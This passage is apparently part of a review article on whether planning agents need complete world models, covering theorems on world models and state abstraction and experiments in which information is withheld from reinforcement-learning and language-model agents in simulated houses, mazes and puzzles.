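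The same mistake changes the robot's choice only when $r$ is from 25 to 34. For the other 40 values of $r$ from 0 to 49, the robot still picks the right bet.

These goals are unusual because they amount to bets on how often a particular transition occurs, and an agent can hardly win such bets consistently without knowing the odds. The proof needs only about $n$ of them, a tiny fraction of all possible goals, to recover one probability, but it needs a set of bets for every transition to recover a complete model. A robot that only carries tea by a route that avoids the tiles never faces the bets about them, so the theorem gives no reason to think it needs to know how slippery they are.

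An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work immediately, but not whether that action works 51% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that it is impossible to derive useful limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

An agent could also be very capable in the theorem's sense and still know little about rare events. If a transition happens 1% of the time, the theorem limits the error to about 1.5 percentage points for $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. The limit drops below 1 percentage point only when the agent can handle goals of depth greater than 221. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover worlds where damage can be permanent, such as one with breakable vases.

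### Agents that randomize or can't see the state

The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and that observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

Randomizing makes it harder to infer what an agent knows from its choices. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two opposite bets wins half the time without knowing anything about the tiles, so its shortfall is never more than a half. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below 0.5. The limit on the error is also looser than for an agent that doesn't randomize. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101, it is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

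Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for an agent that doesn't randomize. For example, the robot could choose between skidding on its next crossing and making three crossings in a row without a skid. If it skids on 30% of crossings, the chances are 30% and 34%, so it should choose the three safe crossings. If the second option requires four safe crossings, its chance drops to 24%, and the robot should choose the skid. If the robot always makes the best choice, these two choices alone place the probability of a skid between 0.28 and 0.32.

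The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually cross the tiles as often as it needs to. Its only real decision is which bet to make at the start, which requires knowing the odds. The agent may achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

Cifuentes notes that the result no longer holds if we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes. When all states look the same, the agent observes the same thing whatever the transition probabilities are, so its best policy doesn't depend on them and nobody can recover them from that policy. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might break the result. Hiding the state from an agent therefore doesn't remove its need to know how the world works, as long as we judge it by what really happens.

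An agent often has to work out which of several worlds it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that observes its current state but not which set of transition probabilities applies. Suppose the robot works in two houses with identical halls, except that one hall has a slippery floor. If the robot must drive slowly in the slippery hall and fast in the other, its memory on reaching the hall has to be different in each house.

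Yamin and colleagues prove a lower limit on this difference, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution of memory states in both houses) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the right speed is worth 10 units more than the wrong one, and the robot always passes through the hall. If its policy comes within 1 unit of the best possible in both houses, the difference must be at least 0.8, ignoring discounting. If some speed is nearly best in both houses, the proof requires no difference, even though the floors behave differently.

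### Merging states

Designers can exploit this by building models that leave things out on purpose. One method is *state abstraction*, which merges several states so that the planner treats them as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared five rules for deciding which states to merge. From the strictest to the loosest, merged states must have:

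1. the same rewards and transitions
2. the same value for each action, whichever policy the agent follows afterwards
3. the same value for each action, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards
4. the same best action, with the same value
5. the same best action.

Walsh, Li and Littman restate the main result in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The best plan in the simplified model is also best in the real world under any of the first four rules, but it may not be under the fifth.

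Keeping the best action in each place isn't enough to plan well. Suppose two doors lead out of the hall, and behind each of them the robot's best action is to drive straight on. Behind the left door, this takes it to the customer, for a reward of 10. Behind the right door, it leads to an empty room, for a reward of 0. The left door is also a minute further away, which reduces the total reward by 1. Under the fifth rule, the planner can merge the two places behind the doors into one with an average reward of 5. The merged model still gives the best action behind either door, but it makes the right door look better (5 against 4), so the robot goes through that door and gets 0 instead of 9.

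The rules can make models much smaller. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world in which the state consists of the agent's two coordinates, a colour and a counter. If the colour and the counter each have 100 settings, they multiply the number of states by 10,000. The third rule lets the planner ignore the counter, and the fourth lets it ignore the colour as well, leaving only the coordinates. The fifth also removes one of the coordinates, and the planner then finds a worse plan.

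Few states have exactly the same values, so it is more practical to merge states that are merely similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, derive limits on what this costs. If the third rule holds only approximately, with values that differ by up to $\epsilon$, the planner's regret is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 2 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 200, which guarantees nothing because the maximum possible is 100. As in the simulation lemma, the worst case grows with the square of the effective horizon.

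Merging states with similar rewards and transitions gives a far weaker guarantee. In a world with 100 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 limits the loss in value to about 1,800, when the most that can be lost is 10. Many small differences in where actions lead can add up to a large difference in value, so it is safer to merge states with similar values than states with similar rewards and transitions.

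### Models that are wrong about states but right about values

A model can be wrong about every transition and still be good enough for planning. Many planners use their model only to evaluate policies, by repeating one operation. They take a function $v$ that gives each state a value, and compute the expected reward of the next step plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and set of functions if this operation gives the same result with both models for every policy and function in those sets.

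Suppose being in the study is worth 4, being in the hall 3 and being in the bedroom 2. One action takes the robot to the study or the bedroom with equal probability, so the next state is worth 3 on average. A model in which the action always leads to the hall also gives 3. This model has the largest possible error, 2, by the measure used in the simulation lemma, but the error makes no difference to the planner.

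Now a new customer changes the value of being in the bedroom to 0. The correct average falls to 2, but the model still gives 3. Each extra value function that a model has to get right rules out some of the wrong models. Grimm and colleagues put an upper limit on the number of independent ways a model can still be wrong. In a world with ten states and two actions, each new function that isn't a combination of earlier ones lowers that limit by up to 20. With ten such functions and a full range of policies, only the true model remains.

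This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. An agent with one task can use any of many inaccurate models. As it takes on more tasks, fewer of these models work, and those that do are closer to the truth.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that training a model to predict transitions as accurately as possible can miss a value-equivalent model, even when the software can represent one. A small model that can't capture everything may use its capacity on the wrong details. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go by planning with its own learned model.

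### Does a more accurate model give better plans?

If only some errors matter, a model's overall accuracy should be a poor guide to how well an agent plans with it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, using 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. They measured accuracy by the probability each model gave to what happened next. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert performance tended to produce higher rewards, but accuracy on data covering the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship with reward.

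They then took a good model of the cart and searched for small changes that would make its plans worse without making its predictions less accurate. They changed only the last layer of the network, which holds about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data improved slightly. Ordinary training doesn't look for such changes, but a standard accuracy score wouldn't reveal them.

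Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight in training to states near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce. But performance fell when they trained models only on states very close to that path, because the cart inevitably strayed a little and the model was then unreliable. A useful model therefore has to cover the states an agent is likely to reach by mistake, as well as those on its intended route.

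Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) review the remedies that researchers have since proposed in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Not All Errors Matter*. In their small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions, such as a colour and some drifting objects.

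Wang and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to a perfect model's predictions of the relevant numbers and of the distractions. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1% of each other. The one with its errors in the distractions reached the goal 97% of the time, while the one with most of its errors in the relevant numbers reached it 37% of the time. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. The correlation was −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers alone.

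In a later version of the task, the colour showed which of two exits was safe. A model with noise in its colour predictions had succeeded 97% of the time on the earlier version, but the same model succeeded 82% of the time on this one.

The distractions were harmless partly because the planner was designed to ignore them. Results were less predictable with models that learned from data. Wang and colleagues trained one such model to predict only the relevant numbers. It had the lowest error on those numbers of the seven learned models they compared, but the planner using it reached the goal only 4% of the time. Over several steps, the model's predictions drifted into situations unlike any in its training data. Leaving out irrelevant details can therefore still make planning worse if the model relies on them to make its next prediction.

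Another model learned from random movements, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it had not learned that the agent carries the key after picking it up, so it predicted that the door would stay shut. The agent never reached the goal because the model lacked this one fact, just as missing the hidden rules made plans fail in office software.

Standard training also scores a model only on the action someone actually took, whereas a planner needs to know how the result would differ with another action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that a model trained on camera images can achieve a low error by predicting that the scene will continue much as before, while barely responding to changes of action. More varied training data may not be enough to fix this. In *When Low Prediction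 Error Misleads Planning* (2026), varying the actions in the data improved predictions of their effects on three tasks, but none of eight comparisons showed a clear improvement in planning.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* compares three models. The two with the most accurate one-step predictions did worse on distant goals than an agent that acted at random.

### How people simplify

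People also plan with incomplete models. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues had volunteers navigate on-screen mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers compared the answers with a mathematical account of how an efficient planner would simplify the maze. Such a planner considers only some of the obstacles, choosing them by weighing how well the resulting plan works in the real maze against how many obstacles it must keep in mind.

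The volunteers reported more awareness of the obstacles that this account predicted they would include, and remembered them better. An obstacle that blocks a tempting route is worth thinking about, but leaving out one in a corner that no sensible route passes through makes planning easier without making the plan worse.

The volunteers, though, could see the whole maze and knew their goal before they decided what to ignore. Someone who withholds information from an agent makes that decision for it, perhaps without knowing which tasks it will face. They could leave out an obstacle that doesn't matter for one goal but blocks the only good route to another.

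### Which omissions are harmless?

Leaving something out of a world model does no harm if the ranking of the available plans stays the same. Suppose a new carpet outside the kitchen slows the robot down by a minute but isn't in its world model. If every route crosses the carpet, the robot underestimates every journey by a minute but still picks the fastest route. If only one route crosses it, the robot may pick a slower one. For example, if the robot expects the carpeted route to take 10 minutes and the alternative 10.5, it chooses the carpeted route, which actually takes 11, and loses half a minute.

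The ranking can even change without harm, as long as the best plan stays on top. If a model's estimate of each plan's value is off by at most $D$, and the best plan beats every other by more than $2D$, the agent still chooses it. When the fastest route takes 10 minutes and the next fastest takes 14, the robot can misjudge each route's time by almost two minutes and still choose correctly. When they take 10 and 10.5 minutes, it can be off by just under a quarter of a minute, but choosing the second route would add only half a minute to the trip.

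A harmless omission can become harmful when the agent gets a new option. Suppose the robot may now refuse any order that would take more than 12 minutes to deliver. The carpet slows every route equally, so it didn't affect which route was fastest. But a robot that doesn't know about the carpet will now accept an order that it expects to take 11.5 minutes when it will actually take 12.5.

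## What happened when information was withheld from learned agents?

Researchers have also tested the claim by hiding information from trained agents and measuring how much worse they do. In an early experiment, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone (*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, 2015) made Atari video games flicker, so that at each step the agent saw either the whole screen or nothing. Scores changed gradually with the share of frames shown, and they dropped less for agents with a memory than for agents that used only the last few frames.

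This looks fairly close to the strong claim, partly because of how Hausknecht and Stone hid the frames. A random half of the frames still includes a fair sample of everything that happens in the game. The picture also changes little between frames, so an agent that remembers the last one it saw can often fill in a blank one. Newer experiments tend to withhold one kind of fact instead, such as where objects are or what another agent is doing. Many use agents built on language models, and their results are much less regular.

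### Two agents in one house

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, gave two agents in a simulated house a shared job, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. One agent is a robot, and the other plays a human, who can also clean, fill and switch on things. They plan separately, using the same language model. Both know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects, and they can't send each other messages.

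The researchers switched on and off two extra sources of information, both available only while the agents were in the same room. One let the agents pool what they knew about the position and condition of every object. The other showed each agent what its partner was visibly doing, such as walking down the hallway or picking up an apple, and which objects the partner could see at that moment. The researchers tested every combination on the same 1,000 tasks with four language models. Agents using the two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) also did the tasks with a complete and constantly updated record of every object in the house.

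The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average number of simulator steps per task.

| What each agent could observe | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own view only | 60.9%, 4,214 | 76.0%, 3,056 | 80.4%, 4,118 | 82.3%, 3,857 |
| Own view and pooled object knowledge | 54.3%, 4,914 | 76.9%, 3,041 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 82.2%, 2,951 |
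| Own view and partner's activity | 58.8%, 4,022 | 76.2%, 3,425 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 83.6%, 3,112 |
| Own view and both extra sources | 62.3%, 3,781 | 77.5%, 3,095 | 81.1%, 2,911 | 82.4%, 2,794 |
| Every object in the house | 64.7%, 2,383 | 76.9%, 1,742 | not tested | not tested |

Each setting ran only once. The standard error of a single success rate is 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

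For the three stronger models, success barely depended on what the agents could observe, but speed often did. Pooling object knowledge cut Gemini's average by 25%, from 4,118 steps to 3,081, while its success stayed near 80%. It cut DeepSeek's average by 23%. Much of the reduction came at the end of the task, when the robot had finished but the simulated human was still working. In Gemini's runs, the share of the human's planning that took place after the robot had stopped fell from 36.3% to 20.5% when both extra information sources were enabled.

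The complete record of objects shortened episodes by 43% for both Llama models, mostly because the agents no longer had to search. The robot using the 70B model first picked something up after 387 steps, compared with 909 when it had only its own view. But the 70B model completed 76.9% of its tasks, the same share as with pooled object knowledge. The 8B model completed 64.7%, only slightly more than the 62.3% it completed with both partial sources.

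Performance did not fall in proportion to the information withheld. With only its own view, the 70B model took 75% more steps than with the complete record, but its success rate was less than one percentage point lower. Pooling object knowledge saved this model 15 steps, while the complete record saved 1,314. The 8B model's success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3% and then rose to 64.7% as it received more information about the objects.

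The drop to 54.3% is about three times the standard error of a difference between two runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the 8B model couldn't identify which objects its partner was already dealing with, because the pooled record didn't show who had moved what. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the model's recovery to 62.3% when it was also shown what its partner was doing.

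The kind of information also mattered more than the amount. The study measured what share of the agents' work was moving things unnecessarily. For the 70B model, the complete record of objects reduced this share only from 39.4% to 35.6%, because two agents with the same correct information can still both decide to fetch the same cup. Seeing the partner's activity reduced it from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek, although the agents could see each other only when they were in the same room.

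### Guessing compared with looking

An agent can try to guess what it can't observe. Szlatincsán and colleagues also tested telling the agents to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own, which lowered success in 19 of 20 comparisons. DeepSeek's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points when it had only its own view, but by 2.4 when it had both extra sources of information.

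The researchers think the agents acted on wrong predictions and left jobs undone that they expected their partner to do. Even with every object in view, the Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time. DeepSeek completed more tasks than any other model, but its robot was the worst at predicting its partner when it had only its own view.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares guessing with looking. An agent has to collect a coin from a named room in a nine-room building, without knowing which rooms connect. An assume-first planner guesses the missing connections and plans a full route to the coin. When it tries to go through a door that isn't there, the simulator rejects the move and the planner tries again. A look-first planner uses only connections it has seen, so it goes to an unexplored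 room, looks around and extends its plan from there.

The table gives results for DeepSeek-Flash on 100 of these problems.

| Planner | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-first | 100% | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| Assume-first | 99% | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| Assume-first, with statistics about the layouts | 100% | 1.47 | 2.47 |

Without statistics about the layouts, guessing saved almost no calls and caused about three failed attempts per problem. The results for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B were similar. With statistics (for example, that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of the layouts), the assume-first planner made about 40% fewer calls than the look-first planner but still failed more often.

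The statistics were also exactly right for the test layouts. When the models had to write a formal description of the building, they treated the more probable statements almost as facts. Gemini sometimes put back a likely connection even after observing that it didn't exist. Huang and colleagues did not test wrong statistics, but this habit suggests that wrong statistics could do a lot of damage.

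Hiding the map did more harm when the coin was farther away, even though between 8 and 11 connections were missing whether it was near or far. Averaged over the three models, the assume-first planner without statistics failed 1.9 times per problem when the coin was two moves away and 4.2 times when it was five or six moves away. The look-first planner hardly ever failed at any distance, but its calls rose from 3.1 to 6.6. Both counts more than doubled on the longer routes, which depended on more of the missing connections.

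We can't directly compare these success rates with those of agents that had the full map, because agents with the map got one attempt and agents without it got between 9 and 12. One version of the look-first agent used DeepSeek-Flash to translate the problem into a formal language for a separate solver. It solved 69% of the problems with the map and 99% without it. The map didn't cause the lower success rate. Nearly all the failures with the map happened because the model wrote down the wrong current location for the agent, a mistake that only the agents without the map had a chance to correct.

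Huang and colleagues also tested the planners in a five-room house, where an agent has to find an object and move it to another room. Common sense about where people keep things can replace the statistics there. Both planners solved every problem, but the assume-first planner using Qwen averaged 2.67 failures and 3.67 calls per problem, compared with 0.14 failures and 5.89 calls for the look-first planner.

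The better choice therefore depends on how much harm a failed action does. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing when mistakes are easy to undo, such as a wrong click on a familiar website, and looking first when they aren't, as in a laboratory procedure. An agent can also start by guessing and switch to looking after some failures. In the coin task with statistics, a planner that did this using DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.01 failed attempts and 2.71 calls.

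### When the agent doesn't think to look

Looking first works only if the agent realizes there is something to find out. In one task from *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, the agent rearranges coloured blocks to match a target and has an inventory that holds at most one block. In the harder version, the agent doesn't know what is in the inventory at the start, but it can check.

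The paper's method, InfoSeeker, has a language model plan actions purely to gather information or check its assumptions before it plans the task. The table compares it with two other planners that use the same model, Gemini Flash 2.0. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and LLM3 writes a new plan after each failure.

| Planner | One stack, inventory known | One stack, inventory hidden | Several stacks, inventory known | Several stacks, inventory hidden |
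|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 68% | 22% | 30% | 6% |
| LLM3 | 86% | 0% | 42% | 36% |
| InfoSeeker | 82% | 62% | 42% | 34% |

Hiding the contents of a space for a single block reduced LLM3's success from 86% to zero on tasks with one stack. On tasks with several stacks, where LLM3 usually failed anyway, its success fell by only 6 percentage points.

When the inventory was hidden, InfoSeeker kept about three quarters of its success rate on the single-stack tasks with one model. With GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 84% to 34%, though no other method got above 20%. On tasks with several stacks, InfoSeeker did no better than LLM3 with either model. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more likely to inspect the inventory without being told to.

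### Keeping track of what is unknown

An agent can also make poor use of the observations it has. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the tiger problem, where each report of the tiger's location is right 85% of the time. When the model received only the latest report, it opened a door immediately in all 40 runs and chose correctly in 32. The results were the same when the model was asked to keep a description of its beliefs in words.

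In a third version, a separate program calculated the exact belief state using Bayes' theorem and gave it to the model. The model then listened another 1.45 times on average and opened the right door in 38 of the 40 runs. The other two versions, which lacked explicit probabilities, could also have listened more but did not.

The size of this improvement is uncertain. In a separate set of 25 runs, the same system chose correctly only 21 times. The three versions also showed no clear difference in reward on a larger task, attacking a simulated computer network with 64 possible hidden states.

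Chattopadhayay and Halder also stopped the program from using any observations, so the belief stayed at 50% for each door. The model opened the right door in only one of 25 runs, and in 23 it was still listening when time ran out after 20 turns. It was sensible not to open either door, because listening for all 20 turns gives a reward of −20, while opening a door at random gives −45 on average, despite a far higher success rate.

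The program could calculate exact beliefs because it had a complete model of the tiger problem. A household robot has no such model, so *Grounded in Imagination* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write its own beliefs. The paper's system, BeliefAct, lists questions that matter for the task, such as where a bottle of face cream is, and gives each possible answer a probability. It also notes what the robot should observe if an answer is right, then revises the probabilities to fit what the robot observes.

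The method was tested on 240 simulated household tasks. Some tasks hid the locations of objects, some left out part of the instructions, and in others someone moved objects while the robot wasn't looking. Four other methods used the same language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all four could keep notes.

In one task, a robot had to divide six foods between two countertops, each of which already held one example, but the instructions left out the sorting rule. BeliefAct assigned a 95% probability to baked foods going on one side and everything else on the other. It placed all the food, but the task didn't end as it had predicted. It then considered whether the rule was to separate cooked dishes from cold snacks, swapped a sugar cookie with some fried chicken, and finished in 24 rounds. The other four methods reached the 200-round limit without finishing.

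That was an unusually good case. Across the 60 tasks with an unstated rule, BeliefAct completed 78.3%, compared with 71.7% to 80.0% for the other methods. But it took an average of 79 rounds to finish, compared with 81 to 99 for the others.

How much the beliefs helped depended on the time the robot had. The next table compares BeliefAct with the simplest other method, which kept notes but no explicit beliefs, across all 240 tasks.

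| Rounds allowed | Tasks completed without explicit beliefs | Tasks completed by BeliefAct |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 49.6% | 57.1% |
| 60 | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| 200 | 84.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues explain that a robot with 200 rounds can undo most of its mistakes, so poor beliefs usually slow it down without making it fail. With 60 rounds, the same delay often keeps it from finishing. Someone who tested only the longest limit might conclude that keeping track of beliefs hardly matters.

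BeliefAct saved the most time when the house changed out of the robot's view. In the tasks of this kind that Li and colleagues analysed more closely, all five methods took 11 to 13 rounds to reach the first sign of a change. BeliefAct then needed 19.8 more rounds on average, compared with 24.7 for the method without explicit beliefs.

In one of these tasks, a housemate would bring items to a table in response to some trigger, but only if the table already had an item on it. BeliefAct considered several possible triggers and put an item on the table before testing them. It found that opening cupboards was the trigger, and later opened one just to get another item delivered. It finished in 31 rounds, compared with 67 for the simplest method.

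The beliefs helped even though they were often wrong. In the tasks with hidden rules or outside changes, BeliefAct's top answer was right 21% of the time before a relevant observation and 44% of the time after it. BeliefAct was overconfident about rules and sometimes declared a task complete too early, and it couldn't undo that declaration.

### Did the agents lack information, reasoning or skill?

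In most of these experiments, the agents could find out what they didn't know by walking into a room, opening a cupboard or inspecting an inventory, and a wrong move rarely did permanent harm. Missing information therefore mainly caused delays and failed actions. Success fell steeply when an agent didn't look, as with LLM3 and the hidden block, or when it had no way to learn anything, as in the tiger problem with observations blocked. The small losses elsewhere don't show that an agent would do as well if it could never get the information.

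The losses were also small because the agents mostly failed for reasons other than not knowing where objects were. In the two-agent house, the 70B Llama model failed at 24.0% of its tasks with only its own view and 23.1% with the complete record of objects. For the 8B model, the figures were 39.1% and 35.3%. Adding a constant view of what the partner was doing didn't raise either model's success.

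Changing the language model affected success much more than changing what the agent could see. The 70B model completed 76.0% of tasks with only its own view, while the 8B model completed 64.7% with every object in view. Seeing every object did make up for the 8B model's slowness, as it took 2,383 steps compared with 3,056 for the 70B model.

The format a model has to plan in can also limit how well it plans. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen in the five-room house with the same facts missing each time. It solved every problem when it wrote the plan itself. When it had to describe the problem in a formal language for a separate solver, it solved only 26% by assuming what it hadn't seen and 30% by looking first.

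For robots that must also move around and handle objects, the bottleneck may be physical skill. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*, Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions directly into a robot's movements. Its training included 1,200 hours of recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. Even so, the best entry in a 2025 competition on the same 50 household tasks completed only 12.4% of them on average.

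Choe and colleagues left object handling to the learned model but used a conventional route planner to move the robot between places. Without further training, the average share of each task's goals that the robot achieved rose by 113%. The robot did better on 31 tasks, the same on 16 and worse on 3. It did not improve on tasks where the hard part was delicate handling, such as chopping vegetables.

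It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from skill and how much from information. Neither version started with the objects' locations, but the route planner had a map of the house and a procedure for searching it. In one task, the robot had to fetch a trash can that it couldn't see from where it started. The learned model alone made no progress, while the combined system explored until it found the can and drove to it.

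## When does knowing less produce better plans?

In the two-agent house, the weakest language model completed fewer tasks when it also received its partner's knowledge of where objects were. Good's theorem rules this out for an ideal planner, so if an agent does better with less information, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for that agent. Improving the agent can fix some violations of these assumptions but not others, so it matters which assumption is false.

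### Too much to process

Good's theorem assumes unlimited processing, so an ideal planner always finds the relevant information and ignores the rest. Language models often fail to do this. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. Adding the passage lowered the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

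Even meaningless text can distract a model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings in front of exam questions (a token is a word or part of one). On a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, from 81.2% to 79.1%. On the tenth of the questions where the letters did the most harm, it fell by 26 points, after a correction for chance. The average hid most of this damage because other questions became easier. An agent that takes many steps could therefore fail at one of them because of irrelevant text, even if its average accuracy per step hardly changes.

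A longer input can by itself make a model perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), scrambling the order of the statements in a problem also made models less accurate, although the problem was still solvable.

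Agents accumulate a lot of text during long tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The agents still had the relevant information, but they mostly lost track of their goal and repeated themselves.

One test of an agent that operates desktop software through screenshots is relevant to whether designers should show agents less, but it is hard to interpret. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by the openJiuwen team at Huawei, describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 5, that keeps its last three screenshots. The software around the model also reminds it of things like unsaved work and how many actions it has left. This agent scored 83.19 points out of 93 on 93 tasks that each involve several applications. The team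 then switched off the reminders and changed the number of screenshots.

| Screenshots kept | Reminders | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | On | 83.19 | |
| Latest only | Off | 77.08 | 6.11 |
| All | Off | 78.08 | 5.11 |

The team's explanation is that an agent with one screenshot can no longer see the window it is copying from, while an agent with all of them, up to 112 images in a single request, has to work out which ones are out of date. But both versions also lacked reminders, which could account for the whole loss in each. Without reminders, keeping every screenshot scored one point higher than keeping one, and that difference may be chance because each version was run only once. The test therefore doesn't establish that the old screenshots did any harm.

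In other experiments, cutting an agent's history hurt its performance. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents did best with their unaltered history at every task length tested. Compressing the history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer, while padding it didn't significantly change the rate of decline. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents completed fewer tasks as the space for their history shrank, even though they could look up whatever the compression had removed.

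These results are consistent with the ones on distraction. Removing only irrelevant text should help, but whoever shortens the history has to know which parts are irrelevant, and the agent was already bad at judging that.

Extra information can also take time or money to use, which breaks the assumption that it is free. Programmers often give coding agents a file that describes the project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents and found that such files consistently raised the cost and the number of steps, with no statistically significant effect on success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents. When those agents failed, it was because they wrote the wrong code, not because they lacked facts about the project.

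### Too little data

An ideal planner also starts with the right probabilities. A learner that has to estimate them from a small sample may do better if it ignores some of its inputs.

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities has more people, the rule checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether the city has a top football team. It stops at the first clue that differs between the cities and ignores the rest. Another rule, tallying, uses every clue but gives each the same weight.

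Averaged over 20 studies, both rules predicted new cases better than multiple regression, a standard method that estimates a separate weight for each clue. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues per guess, while the other rule and regression each used 7.7. Regression was better only at fitting the cases it had already seen. Before they heard the results, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

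Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no method can predict. Each extra clue can reduce bias, but it also adds something to estimate, which raises variance.

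Suppose the tea robot's deliveries take a minute longer on average on rainy days than on dry days, and that delivery times in the same weather have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The robot has records of one delivery per day for equal numbers of rainy and dry days. If it ignores the weather, its predictions are biased by half a minute on both kinds of day, however much data it has. If it computes a separate average for each kind of day, its predictions are unbiased, but each average uses only half the data.

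| Days of each kind | Error if it ignores the weather | Error with separate averages | Error if it uses part of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

With 10 rainy and 10 dry days, the robot's error is lower if it doesn't know whether it rained, but with 50 of each, its error is higher. Errors are in squared minutes and leave out noise.

The last column is for a robot that has a rough idea in advance of how much the weather usually matters. It adjusts its predictions by 36% of the measured difference after 10 days of each kind, and by 74% after 50. It beats both other methods every time.

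Critics of the "less is more" view make the same point. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) prove that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian inference with prior beliefs so strong that no data can change them. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, equivalent to inference with effectively no prior beliefs. Priors of medium strength beat tallying on all of the same 20 datasets. They conclude that discarding information is never optimal, and that these rules succeed because they happen to suit the tasks.

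Gigerenzer and Brighton agree that the rules don't suit every task. In one artificial environment, take-the-best did worse than a variant that also considers how the clues depend on each other. Ignoring a clue may still be the best choice for a learner that doesn't know which prior to use.

Using fewer clues doesn't always save effort, either. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) found in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* that take-the-best was slower to apply than tallying and did worse under time pressure, because people had to find the right clue first. The result reversed when a different layout made the clues easier to find.

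### Mistaking an effect for a cause

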